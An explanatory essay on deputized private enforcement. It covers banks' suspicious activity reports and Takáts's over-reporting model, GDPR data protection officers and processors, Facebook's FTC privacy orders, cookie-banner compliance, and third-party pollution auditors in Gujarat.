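A bank that has never heard of Ben may still notice unusual transactions by the furniture importer and file a suspicious activity report (SAR). American financial firms file more than four million SARs a year.

### How a bank makes a report

Suppose the importer deposits $9,500 in cash on four days of the same week, which sets off the software's alert for deposits just under $10,000. The analyst may close the alert if, for example, a warehouse sale that week explains the cash. Otherwise the analyst opens a case, collects records and perhaps asks Ana where the cash came from. If the deposits still look suspicious, the bank describes them in a SAR and sends it to FinCEN.

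Most alerts never lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large banks by their lobby group, the Bank Policy Institute, counted about 16 million alerts in 2017 and just over 640,000 SARs, or one SAR for every 25 alerts. The group later told FinCEN that a SAR takes 21.41 hours on average, ten times FinCEN's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Part of the disagreement is over whether to count the time analysts spend reviewing alerts and turning them into cases.

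The bank must keep the report secret from Ana, but it can discuss the facts behind the report. Five agencies reminded banks of this in September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026). The bank can ask Ana where the cash came from, or tell her that it has restricted her account because it suspects fraud.

The report goes into a database that 464 federal, state and local agencies can search. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs (about 13,000 a day), up from 4.3 million in 2022. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, including 2.2 million from banks and credit unions. The two counts also differ for 2024, so they presumably include different filings.

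### The crying wolf model

The government may fine a bank for failing to file a report, but not for reporting somebody innocent. Takáts (2006) worked out the consequences in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*.

In his model, a bank handles a transfer that may or may not be money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer, which gives it a hint but never proof, and then decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, because a short form can't convey everything a branch knows about a customer. The government then chooses how hard to investigate, and fines the bank if it finds laundering in a transfer the bank didn't report. It can't spare a bank that made a reasonable mistake, because nobody can later reconstruct how suspicious the transfer looked at the time.

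In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 transfers are laundering, and the bank's hint is right 90% of the time. Monitoring marks 1,080 transfers as suspicious, of which 90 are laundering and 990 are legal. So one in 12 suspicious transfers is laundering, compared with one in 892 of the rest.

If the bank reports only the suspicious transfers, the authorities concentrate on those. If they investigate 540 of them and 60 others, they will catch about 45 launderers. If the bank reports all 10,000 transfers, its reports carry no information, and the same 600 investigations, spread evenly, catch only six.

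A bank might still report every transfer if the fine for missing laundering is large enough. A transfer that doesn't look suspicious has a one in 892 chance of being laundering, and the authorities investigate about one in 149 of the transfers the bank doesn't report, so not reporting one carries about a one in 133,000 chance of a fine. If a report costs $100 to file, the bank saves money by reporting every transfer only if the fine exceeds $13.3 million.

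The fine also has to be large enough to make the bank monitor at all. If monitoring costs $10 per transfer, the results are:

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Launderers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $39,000 | Doesn't monitor | 0 | 6 |
| About $340,000 to $13.3 million | Reports suspicious transfers | 1,080 | 45 |
| Above $13.3 million | Reports everything | 10,000 | 6 |

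If the fine is between $39,000 and $340,000, the bank and the government never settle on fixed strategies. A very large fine is worse than no fine, because the same six launderers are caught either way, but with the fine the bank also has to pay for 10,000 reports.

Takáts's first remedy is therefore to lower the fines. Supervisors could also offer what he calls a safe harbor, a promise that banks with a good reporting record won't be fined for a set period.

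His other remedy is to charge banks for each report. With a fine of $20 million, failing to report an unsuspicious transfer costs the bank $151 on average, so it will spend $100 to report it. A $60 fee would raise the cost of reporting to $160, and the bank would stop reporting these transfers. It would still report the suspicious ones, because failing to report one costs it about $11,000. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole so that banks on average lose nothing.

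Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, which is the opposite of what most legislators would do. The authorities investigate harder when more is at stake, and this already raises the risk to a bank that doesn't report. If they investigated 50% more in the example, the bank would start to report everything at a fine of $8.8 million. If software instead cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, the threshold would fall to $1.3 million.

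### Evidence for and against over-reporting

Takáts compared fines, reports and prosecutions in the United States. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, even though estimates of how much money criminals laundered stayed roughly flat. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

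This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because the series is short and covers only one country, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 11, 2001. His count also includes only cases in which money laundering was the most serious offense, so it misses cases in which reports helped convict someone of a worse crime.

A better-designed study, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), reached a contrary result. It compared changes in reporting at Italian banks after inspections with changes at banks that inspectors hadn't visited. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting up to a point, and suggests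 that Italian banks hadn't reached that point.

Banks also file some reports that nobody expects to reveal suspicious activity. Under FinCEN's rules, a bank that serves a marijuana business must file SARs on it even if the business is legal in its state. About 80% of these reports only record that the customer sells marijuana, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025).

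### Do investigators use the reports?

The best-known figure comes from a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which wants lighter rules. At the banks that kept track, investigators followed up on a median of 4% of SARs. That figure is nine years old, and it leaves out many uses of the reports, since an investigator can read one in the database, and even build a case on it, without contacting the bank.

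FinCEN's figures look much better, but they don't show how often banks' reports help catch criminals. Users searched its data more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025, and criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service did so in 94% of their cases, though a search takes almost no effort. The FBI arrested 5,957 people whom it could link to banks' reports. Those links don't show that the reports helped, and some are to routine cash reports, which any business that handles a lot of cash will generate.

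Only 11.7% of the tax investigators' new cases started with a bank's report. Agents seem to use the reports mostly to look up people they already suspect, and only sometimes as tips. This weakens Takáts's argument somewhat. Needless reports make it harder to pick out a good tip, but they do much less harm to an agent who searches the database for one name. A report that looked worthless in 2020 may also be useful when its subject becomes a suspect in 2026.

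Even so, investigators probably use only a small share of the reports. FinCEN lists how many SARs named subjects of FBI investigations in five kinds of cases, including terrorism, corruption and complex financial crime. The counts total about 20,000, or 0.4% of the SARs that firms filed that year. The FBI is one of 464 agencies, so the overall share must be higher, but nobody has published it.

FinCEN also surveyed the people who search its data, and 91% of the roughly 1,400 respondents called the information valuable. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the usefulness of the results. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that police will always prefer more information to less. It also argues that the searches should have required a warrant. None of these figures measure the privacy lost through warrantless searches, or through needless reports that disclose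 lawful customers' finances to the government.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) that more than 72% of staff surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in investigations. But in 2022 GAO reported that most agencies don't collect data on how they use the reports or whether the reports affect the outcome of cases. FinCEN therefore can't tell banks which of their reports were useful, which leaves banks with little to guide them except the fear of a fine.

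### Does the system reduce crime?

In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) estimated the policy's effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1%, and argued that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the money recovered.

American figures are less extreme, but costs are still well above recoveries. The 19 banks in the lobby group's survey spent about $2.4 billion on this work in 2017. In fiscal 2023 to 2025, seizures averaged $799 million a year in tax investigators' cases where the main suspect appeared in a bank's report. The comparison is rough because it covers only a few banks and one agency, in different years.

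The usual reply is that seizures are the wrong measure, because the system is also meant to deter crime and help convict criminals. The price of laundering partly supports this reply. Takáts cites estimates that launderers charge 5% to 15% of the sum laundered. A drug dealer who pays 10% loses more than ten times as much to the launderer as the average criminal loses to seizures. Launderers would charge something even if banks reported nothing, so only part of that price is due to the reports. Still, even if Pol's estimate of seizures is right, it could leave out most of the system's effect.

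In December 2026 the FATF and two other international bodies concluded that the United States is falling short in combating money laundering, according to *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026).

To settle the question, somebody would have to follow reports from filing to outcome. Agencies could sample SARs at random and record whether anybody opened each one, whether it started or advanced a case, and how the case ended. In 2024 GAO called for a consistent way to track the results of such cases. Deterrence is harder to measure, but researchers could check whether launderers raise their prices after a country tightens its rules.

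One small FinCEN program shows that useful figures can be produced. It works with foreign authorities to intercept money that fraudsters have just stolen. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks sent the program reports of $362.6 million in losses. Its partners froze half of that money and returned $95.5 million.

### Who loses an account

A customer can lose an account without committing a crime or even looking especially suspicious, because banks sometimes drop whole groups of customers instead of judging each one's risk. This practice is known as de-risking.

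The cost of reports helps to explain why banks close accounts. Suppose a shop that sends immigrants' money to their families earns its bank $8,000 a year in profit before reporting costs, and the bank has to file ten suspicious activity reports on it each year. If each report takes 21.41 hours of staff time at $60 an hour, the ten cost nearly $13,000, and the bank loses money on the shop even if every suspicion turns out to be groundless. If FinCEN's lower estimate of the hours is right, the reports cost less than $1,300 and the bank keeps the account. The time a report takes can therefore affect who can have a bank account.

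In 2014 the OCC ordered Merchants Bank of California to strengthen its controls. In February 2015 the bank closed the accounts of companies that sent money to Somalia, where many families live on money from relatives abroad.

The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking named small and medium-sized money transmitters among the customers most affected, along with charities that work in dangerous places and foreign banks that bring in little business. It found that banks based their decisions mainly on profitability, and that compliance costs helped make these customers unprofitable.

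Charities mostly suffer from delays. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, which represents nonprofits, about two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with banks. Slow transfers were the most common complaint, and only about 6% had lost an account. A count of closed accounts would therefore miss most of the problem. On the podcast AML Conversations, the network described some progress since 2016, including exemptions for humanitarian work, but also continuing concerns.

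Banks rely on correspondents, which are banks that handle payments for them in other countries. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments grew. Banks withdrew most from countries with weak controls on criminal money. This may show that they judged the risk correctly, but when a small country loses its last few correspondents, its honest importers also lose the use of them to pay foreign suppliers.

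De-risking may not reduce money laundering. Some customers who lose an account will move their money in cash or through unlicensed dealers, who don't file SARs. The bank's risk falls, but the authorities can see fewer of these customers' transactions.

Secrecy makes a closure harder to challenge. A bank that closes an account after filing several SARs can't mention them, and its safest course is to give no reason. The agencies' September 2026 statement should help a little. It confirms that a bank may tell a customer that a closure relates to suspected fraud, but it doesn't give the customer a right to an explanation.

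In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "fair banking" that told regulators to remove references to "reputation risk" from their guidance and to look for banks that had turned away customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. The order could protect a gun shop that a bank sees as a risk to its reputation. It does less for the money transfer shop in the example, which loses its account because the paperwork costs the bank more than the account earns.

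### Asking for fewer and better reports

Regulators have since started to reduce the paperwork. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking agencies told banks that a cash transaction near the $10,000 limit is not in itself a reason to file a SAR. Banks also don't have to document why they decided against filing.

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed broader changes to banks' programs against money laundering. Treasury officials complained that the existing system too often measures success by the volume of policies and reports, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). Under the proposal, banks could move staff and money from low-risk customers to high-risk ones, and regulators would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, but neither set was final in late October. On November 17 FinCEN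 also proposed changes to the checks on customers. The FDIC (2026), a banking regulator, welcomed these changes because they would give banks more flexibility.

The April proposal resembles Takáts's first remedy. If regulators overlook isolated mistakes, a bank has less reason to report a transfer just to protect itself. The proposal wouldn't have protected TD Bank, since leaving 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored was a systemic failure. But a bank with a milder case of the same problem might expect to go unpunished, and in Takáts's model a bank doesn't monitor at all if the expected penalties are too low.

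The proposal leaves out some changes that would make reports more useful. The consultancy K2 Integrity points out that it doesn't change the rules on SARs themselves or require law enforcement to be more open about how it uses them. Banks would have to try to write useful reports while still hearing little about which ones helped.

The Treasury also still imposes large penalties. In October 2026 it announced $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America for alleged sanctions violations and lapses in its controls on money laundering (Appel, 2026, *BoA pays $1.21B for AML lapses and alleged sanctions violations*). A compliance officer who reads about that case, and knows that a needless report still brings no penalty, will probably keep filing when in doubt.

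## Does data protection law get firms to police themselves and their partners?

A bank can overrule the compliance officer who reports on its customers, and can usually dismiss her too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, tries to give data protection officers more independence. It also makes firms supervise their contractors. European law requires search engines to decide on people's requests to have results about them removed, and websites to get visitors' consent before tracking them. In the United States, regulators have ordered individual companies to supervise app developers.

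### An officer who takes no orders

A company must appoint a data protection officer if its core business involves monitoring people on a large scale or handling large amounts of sensitive data, such as health records. Almost every public authority must appoint one too. The officer advises the organization, checks whether it complies and deals with the regulator. The officer must report directly to top management, and the organization may not tell the officer how to do this work or dismiss or penalize them for doing it.

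The company is policing only its own conduct, so this isn't strictly deputized enforcement. But the officer has a similar conflict of interest, because the officer's findings may cost the employer money.

The best evidence on how officers fare is a 2024 review by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers*. The EDPB brings together Europe's data protection regulators, 25 of which took part in the review. They contacted about 62,000 organizations and officers and received 17,490 answers. One regulator collected 10,257 of these, so the EDPB mostly gives the median or average of the regulators' separate results.

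The law forbids instructing data protection officers on how to do their job, but in the median country, 14% of respondents reported that their officer received such instructions. In eight countries the share was above 20%. Open retaliation seems rarer, with at most 4.35% of respondents in any country reporting that an officer had been dismissed or otherwise penalized.

Organizations neglect their data protection officers more often than they interfere with them. In the median country, only 23% of respondents said the organization always involved its officer in data protection issues. On average, 17% of respondents did not expect the officer to report to top management at all. Some officers also end up checking their own work, since about a third had to draft or carry out the risk assessments on which they should only advise.

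Data protection officers in private companies seem better equipped than those in public bodies. Where regulators questioned only the private sector, 91% of respondents considered the officer's resources sufficient, compared with 66% where regulators questioned only public bodies. The threat of a fine may explain part of the gap, since regulators in some countries can't fine public authorities. Public bodies may also have less money.

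All these figures probably make the organizations look better than they are, because the organizations filled in 15,108 of the questionnaires themselves. On average, 61% of organizations said they followed their officer's advice very well, but only 47% of officers said the same of their organizations. The two groups mostly come from different countries, so exaggeration may not explain the whole gap. The survey also didn't test the main question, whether companies with independent officers break the law less often.

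### Reporting a breach

The GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) also makes firms report their own failures. A hospital that loses patient records to hackers must notify the regulator, where feasible within 72 hours of learning of the theft, unless the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the hospital must generally tell the patients as well.

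The reporting deadline runs from when the hospital becomes aware of a breach, so a hospital that never checks its systems has nothing to report. Arlen and Kraakman saw the same problem in strict liability, where a firm that looks for wrongdoing creates evidence against itself. The GDPR partly addresses this by separately requiring firms to keep data secure and test that security regularly, so failing to check can itself be a violation.

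Firms report a lot of breaches. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 notifications a day across Europe in the year to January 2025. As with banks' suspicious activity reports, the total doesn't show how many cases firms missed or how many reports they filed just to be safe.

### Contracts with processors

When a supermarket hires a payroll company, the GDPR treats the supermarket as the controller, which decides what the data is for, and the payroll company as a processor, which handles the data on its behalf. The supermarket may only hire a processor that gives sufficient guarantees that it will protect the data. Their contract must let the supermarket inspect the payroll company, and must require the payroll company to follow the supermarket's documented instructions and to delete or return the data when the work ends.

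The payroll company also needs the supermarket's permission to subcontract. It must impose the same duties on the subcontractor, and it remains liable to the supermarket if the subcontractor fails to meet them.

This extends Van Loo's idea of the enforcer-firm to almost any organization that hires someone to handle personal data. It should work best when the client is important to the contractor, as Citibank was to its call center. A village school that stores its files with a giant cloud company has the same legal right to inspect, but lacks the staff to do it and the bargaining power to insist. The school will probably rely on the cloud company's certificates, which the GDPR allows it to use as part of its evidence.

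The rules on processors also leave out many business partners. A developer that collects people's data through a social network for its own app isn't working on the network's behalf, so it is usually a controller itself. Facebook's failure to supervise such developers led to the largest privacy penalty the United States had ever imposed.

### What Facebook promised in 2012

Starting in 2010, Facebook gave outside developers data about the users who installed their apps and, by default, about those users' friends. The data about friends could include their birthdays, religious and political views, photos and relationships. Friends could stop this only by changing a setting on a separate page about apps, which people who didn't use apps had no reason to visit.

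The FTC charged that this was deceptive, and Facebook settled. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) describes the resulting order, which became final in August 2012. The order barred Facebook from misleading users about who could get their data. It also required Facebook to run a privacy program "reasonably designed" to address the risks, and every two years an independent professional had to assess the program and certify that it worked.

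Facebook's platform had more than 36 million apps that year. According to the complaint, Facebook generally didn't screen them before handing over data. Developers ticked a box to accept Facebook's terms. An automated tool checked that each app linked to a privacy policy, but Facebook didn't check whether the policy met its rules.

About four months after the order took effect, Facebook removed a warning that friends' apps could obtain what users shared. In April 2014 it announced that apps would no longer get friends' data, but existing apps kept their access for another year. More than two dozen favored developers kept it longer, some until June 2018.

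Facebook also weighed a developer's commercial value when it decided how quickly and severely to punish violations. In 2013 it considered asking apps that spent more than $250,000 on mobile advertising to confirm that they needed their access to data, and cutting off apps that spent less. The screening arithmetic predicts this leniency toward valuable customers. Facebook settled the case, so no court tested the allegations, but the Justice Department took the $250,000 threshold from Facebook's own documents.

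### An assessment that raised no alarm

In 2014 Cambridge Analytica paid Facebook users a small sum to take a personality test. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Bendix and MacKay, 2022) reports that about 270,000 people took it, which gave the firm data on roughly 87 million of their friends, or more than 300 for each person who took the test.

The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Facebook knew by December 2015 that a researcher had improperly sold user data to Cambridge Analytica (SEC 2019). Yet until March 2018 Facebook told investors only that data might be misused. Bendix and MacKay found that when Facebook learned a developer was breaking the rules, a privacy manager would typically call the developer to ask for assurances and do little else.

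The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy program throughout this period. Its 2017 report concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness", even though Cambridge Analytica had collected Facebook users' data long before. The campaign group EPIC (2018) discovered this conclusion through a freedom of information request.

PwC had some reason not to upset Facebook, which had hired it and could replace it. But Facebook had also never told PwC, which was assessing its rules, that it applied them more leniently to valuable developers.

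The scandal broke in March 2018, when major newspapers published insiders' accounts. Facebook then investigated what developers had done with its users' data, but its records were too poor to show where most of the data had gone.

### The $5 billion penalty

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest privacy penalty any authority had previously imposed, according to the FTC (2019). The penalty equaled about a month of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion.

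A new order also requires Facebook to cut off developers who won't certify that they follow its rules or can't justify their need for data. Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify the company's compliance every quarter, and faces civil and criminal penalties for false certification. The FTC can remove the assessor, who must gather evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what managers claim.

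The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2019) argued that Facebook's legal exposure, which included civil penalties on top of its unjust gains, was probably far greater than $5 billion. He also said that his colleagues had cited no analysis of those gains. In a 2012 case against Google, the FTC had obtained more than five times what the company gained. Chopra also objected that Facebook could still decide how much data to collect, as long as it documented the decision.

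Chopra's summary gives no estimate of Facebook's gains, so it is hard to tell whether the penalty exceeded them. But the law allowed a much larger penalty, up to $42,530 per violation. Facebook paid the equivalent of the maximum for about 118,000 violations in a case that affected tens of millions of Americans, though a court might not have counted every user as a separate violation.

The new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, was more critical than PwC had been. It found widespread gaps in the privacy program that would take "substantial additional work" to fix, according to EPIC. In May 2023 the FTC proposed tightening the order again. According to a summary by the law firm WSGR, the FTC alleged, among other things, that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had kept sharing some users' data with developers whose apps they hadn't used for 90 days, despite a public promise to stop.

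The stricter rules for assessors seem to have brought problems to light, but fixing them has been slow. Meta sued to stop the FTC from reopening the case. A lower court dismissed the suit, but an appeals court revived it. In April 2026 the government was asking the lower court to reject Meta's renewed request to stop the reopening (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). If the FTC wins, it could ban Meta from using minors' data to target advertisements or train AI (Yuan and Swift, *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening*, 2026).

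### Why Apple came to comply

Some developers sold extras inside free children's games, and Apple took 30% of the sales. Once a parent entered a password, Apple let the child keep buying for 15 minutes without warning the parent. One child spent $2,600 in a game about a pet hotel.

Parents found the charges on their bills and complained. National news outlets covered the story from late 2010, members of Congress asked the FTC to investigate, and parents filed a class action. Apple resisted at first. In 2012 the FTC asked it to make developers disclose in-app purchases, but over about ten months the share of children's apps that offered them rose from 11% to 30%.

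Apple settled with the parents in 2013 and started explaining the purchases to customers. In 2014 it agreed to pay $32.5 million in refunds and added a warning about the 15-minute window. Bendix and MacKay report that Apple has policed such purchases carefully ever since.

They attribute the difference to what they call an alarm, which requires users to notice the abuse and complain, the press to pick up the complaints, and the company to expect more complaints and government action if it does nothing. Parents could see a charge on a credit card bill, but Facebook's users couldn't see their data leave. Zuckerberg wrote in an email that he couldn't think of a case where leaked data had "caused a real issue for us".

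The argument is plausible and fits some evidence from other fields. Film studios look for pirated copies of their own films, while banks get no complaints from the money launderers they serve. But two companies are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. Apple could fix much of its problem with a warning screen, whereas Facebook would have had to withhold data that made its platform attractive to developers. Part of Apple's failure also concerned its own billing, which a company is ordinarily responsible for and can correct more easily than someone else's conduct.

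The evidence that Apple kept complying is also fairly thin, since it is mostly the absence of further FTC investigations. A more informative test would compare how Apple treats developers who overcharge its customers with how it treats those who secretly pass on customers' data. If Bendix and MacKay are right, Apple should be much stricter with developers who overcharge.

### Google as a judge of privacy claims

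In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices of an auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover his social security debts. More than ten years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive. The search engine has to weigh the request against the public's interest in finding the page. The newspaper could keep the notices online.

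Google therefore makes decisions that a court or regulator would normally make. In *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (2019), Bertram and colleagues, many of them Google employees, analyzed requests to remove 3.2 million links, of which Google removed a little under half. Just 1,000 requesters made 16% of the requests.

By contrast, Google granted nearly all copyright requests, partly because most of them concerned file-sharing sites, while privacy requests call for a judgment about a person's life and the public interest. Wrongly rejecting a copyright notice could also expose Google to heavy damages, whereas a person whose privacy request fails will usually get, at best, an order to remove the link. Google's high refusal rate for privacy requests suggests that a firm will look at claims more carefully when a mistake is unlikely to ruin it, but it doesn't show that Google refuses the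 right ones.

The right to appeal favors removal. Someone whose removal request Google refuses can complain to a data protection regulator or go to court. The publisher of the page has no equivalent right under the GDPR and may never learn of a removal, because European regulators advised search engines in 2014 not to notify publishers routinely. If Google hides a newspaper's accurate report about a dishonest builder, the builder won't complain, and future customers who search the builder's name won't know that a result is missing.

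### Who polices the consent banner?

European law requires a website to get a visitor's consent before it uses most tracking cookies. Many sites buy their consent banners from specialist companies, which also record visitors' choices and pass them to advertisers. These companies have a conflict of interest, because their customers are the websites, which earn more from advertising when visitors agree to tracking.

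Nouwens and colleagues (*Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, 2020) collected the consent banners that the five most popular suppliers had provided to 680 leading British websites. They checked the banners against three minimal requirements: visitors had to consent by a clear action, rejecting everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and the site couldn't tick optional boxes in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three.

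They also ran an experiment with 40 people, which showed why a website might break the rules. Removing the reject button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. A supplier that insisted on the button would cost its customers money and might lose them to a less strict competitor.

Anyone can see when a banner has no reject button, so visibility alone evidently doesn't make firms comply. In Bendix and MacKay's terms, the alarm lacked its last part, because few websites had reason to expect complaints or penalties.

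In May 2021 the campaign group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies and gave them a month to fix their cookie banners. The companies corrected 42% of the violations, but 82% of the companies still had at least one, and noyb filed 422 formal complaints that August. The threat evidently worked quickly on some companies, though many seem to have fixed only the violations that were least costly to fix.

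Large fines had a clearer effect on the biggest sites. In January 2022 France's regulator announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because users needed several clicks to refuse cookies but only one to accept them. Within months, Google began adding a "reject all" button across Europe.

A site with a better cookie banner may still ignore a visitor's choice. Bouhoula and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, used software to click through the notices on 97,000 websites popular in the EU and examine the cookies the sites set. Of the sites that let visitors refuse, 65.4% probably collected their data even after they refused. Visitors can't easily see this kind of violation, so it is much closer to Facebook's case than to Apple's.

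### How often do regulators impose fines?

All these duties depend on a regulator that might punish a firm for neglecting them. Using the EDPB's statistics, noyb calculated that only 1.3% of the cases before the EU's data protection regulators between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Noyb campaigns for tougher enforcement, and the figure includes many small disputes that a company can settle by answering a letter. Even so, a firm that expects about one complaint in 77 to lead to a fine has little reason to spend much on preventing complaints, unless the fine would be very large.

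The largest cases depend heavily on Ireland, because a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator where it has its European headquarters, and Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok have theirs in Ireland. Other regulators can object to the Irish regulator's draft decisions, and the EDPB can overrule it. In 2021 the Irish regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, and after the EDPB intervened the fine was €225 million. In 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but only after the EDPB had rejected the Irish regulator's plan to impose no fine.

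Ireland has since imposed other large fines, including €530 million on TikTok in 2025, so it is hard to call it simply lenient. The more lasting complaint is about delay. The French regulator could act against Google and Facebook without waiting for Ireland because it used the separate law on cookies, which doesn't put one country's regulator in charge.

In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases. The regulation, which applies from April 2027, generally gives the lead regulator 15 months to propose a decision, and up to 12 more in complex cases. A deadline should help where a regulator has been putting off a difficult decision, but it won't give regulators more investigators, and an overstretched regulator could meet it by investigating less thoroughly.

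The same month, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR itself. Firms would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach, and would have to report only breaches likely to put people at high risk. This should reduce defensive reporting, but it would also give firms more room to decide that a breach isn't serious enough to report.

The Commission proposed that visitors be able to refuse cookies with one click, and that a site then wait at least six months before asking again. Browsers would eventually send the user's choice to each site automatically. Websites would have less chance to steer people toward agreeing, and regulators could check compliance by sending refusals to thousands of sites and recording which ones set tracking cookies anyway.

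## Who checks the private enforcer?

A regulator can test a cookie banner from its own office, but it can't see from there how a bank's analyst handled an alert. The inside knowledge that makes a firm a useful enforcer also helps it hide poor enforcement. Manns (2006) called this the "monitoring paradox" in *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*. He argued that policymakers had mostly responded by raising penalties on gatekeepers and had neglected watching them more closely.

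### Paying other people to watch

Manns proposed that governments reward private parties who are well placed to see a gatekeeper fail. These parties could be victims, informants, competitors who sue on the state's behalf, or even the wrongdoers the gatekeeper is supposed to stop.

Manns's test case is American employers, who must confirm that the people they hire may legally work. An employer that wants cheap labor can accept papers it suspects are forged, and the worker has good reason to keep quiet. Manns would offer undocumented workers immunity and temporary worker status if they reported their employers. He compares this to a sting operation, because an employer could no longer trust anyone it hired illegally.

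The offer would make it riskier for employers and workers to collude, but it might also tempt people to take illegal jobs in order to report them. It would reveal only under-enforcement, because nobody would earn a reward for reporting a nervous employer who turned away legal immigrants whose papers looked unusual.

The idea also depends on someone being able to see the failure. Few outsiders can tell that a bank has stopped reviewing its alerts, so the bank's own staff are the most likely to report it.

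### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

More commonly, the firm hires an outside auditor, as Facebook hired PwC. A randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat showed how much audit results depend on who hires the auditor and on what terms.

Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions three times a year. The plants chose and paid these auditors. The rules barred audit firms from serving a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

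*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the state's regulator to change these terms for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants and paid the auditors from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements. Auditors earned a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year. In the second year their pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

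Repeat measurements at the other plants showed that the usual system was unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, while the repeat measurements found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

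The new terms cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using better auditors.

The plants responded by reducing their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The average reduction depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

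The trial can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the 233 plants got all of them. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business even with some repeat measurements. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but something else could have changed at the same time.

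Two conditions in Gujarat may be hard to reproduce elsewhere. First, another laboratory can check a reading by measuring the same chimney, whereas two experts may disagree about whether a bank should have found a transfer suspicious. Second, plants had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the trial.

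### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe, a private certifier, sold websites a seal to show visitors that they handled personal data responsibly. It charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the sites' self-assessments.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each site's sign-up form to see which sites led to junk mail, and it installed sites' programs to check for spyware. By this measure, 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one.

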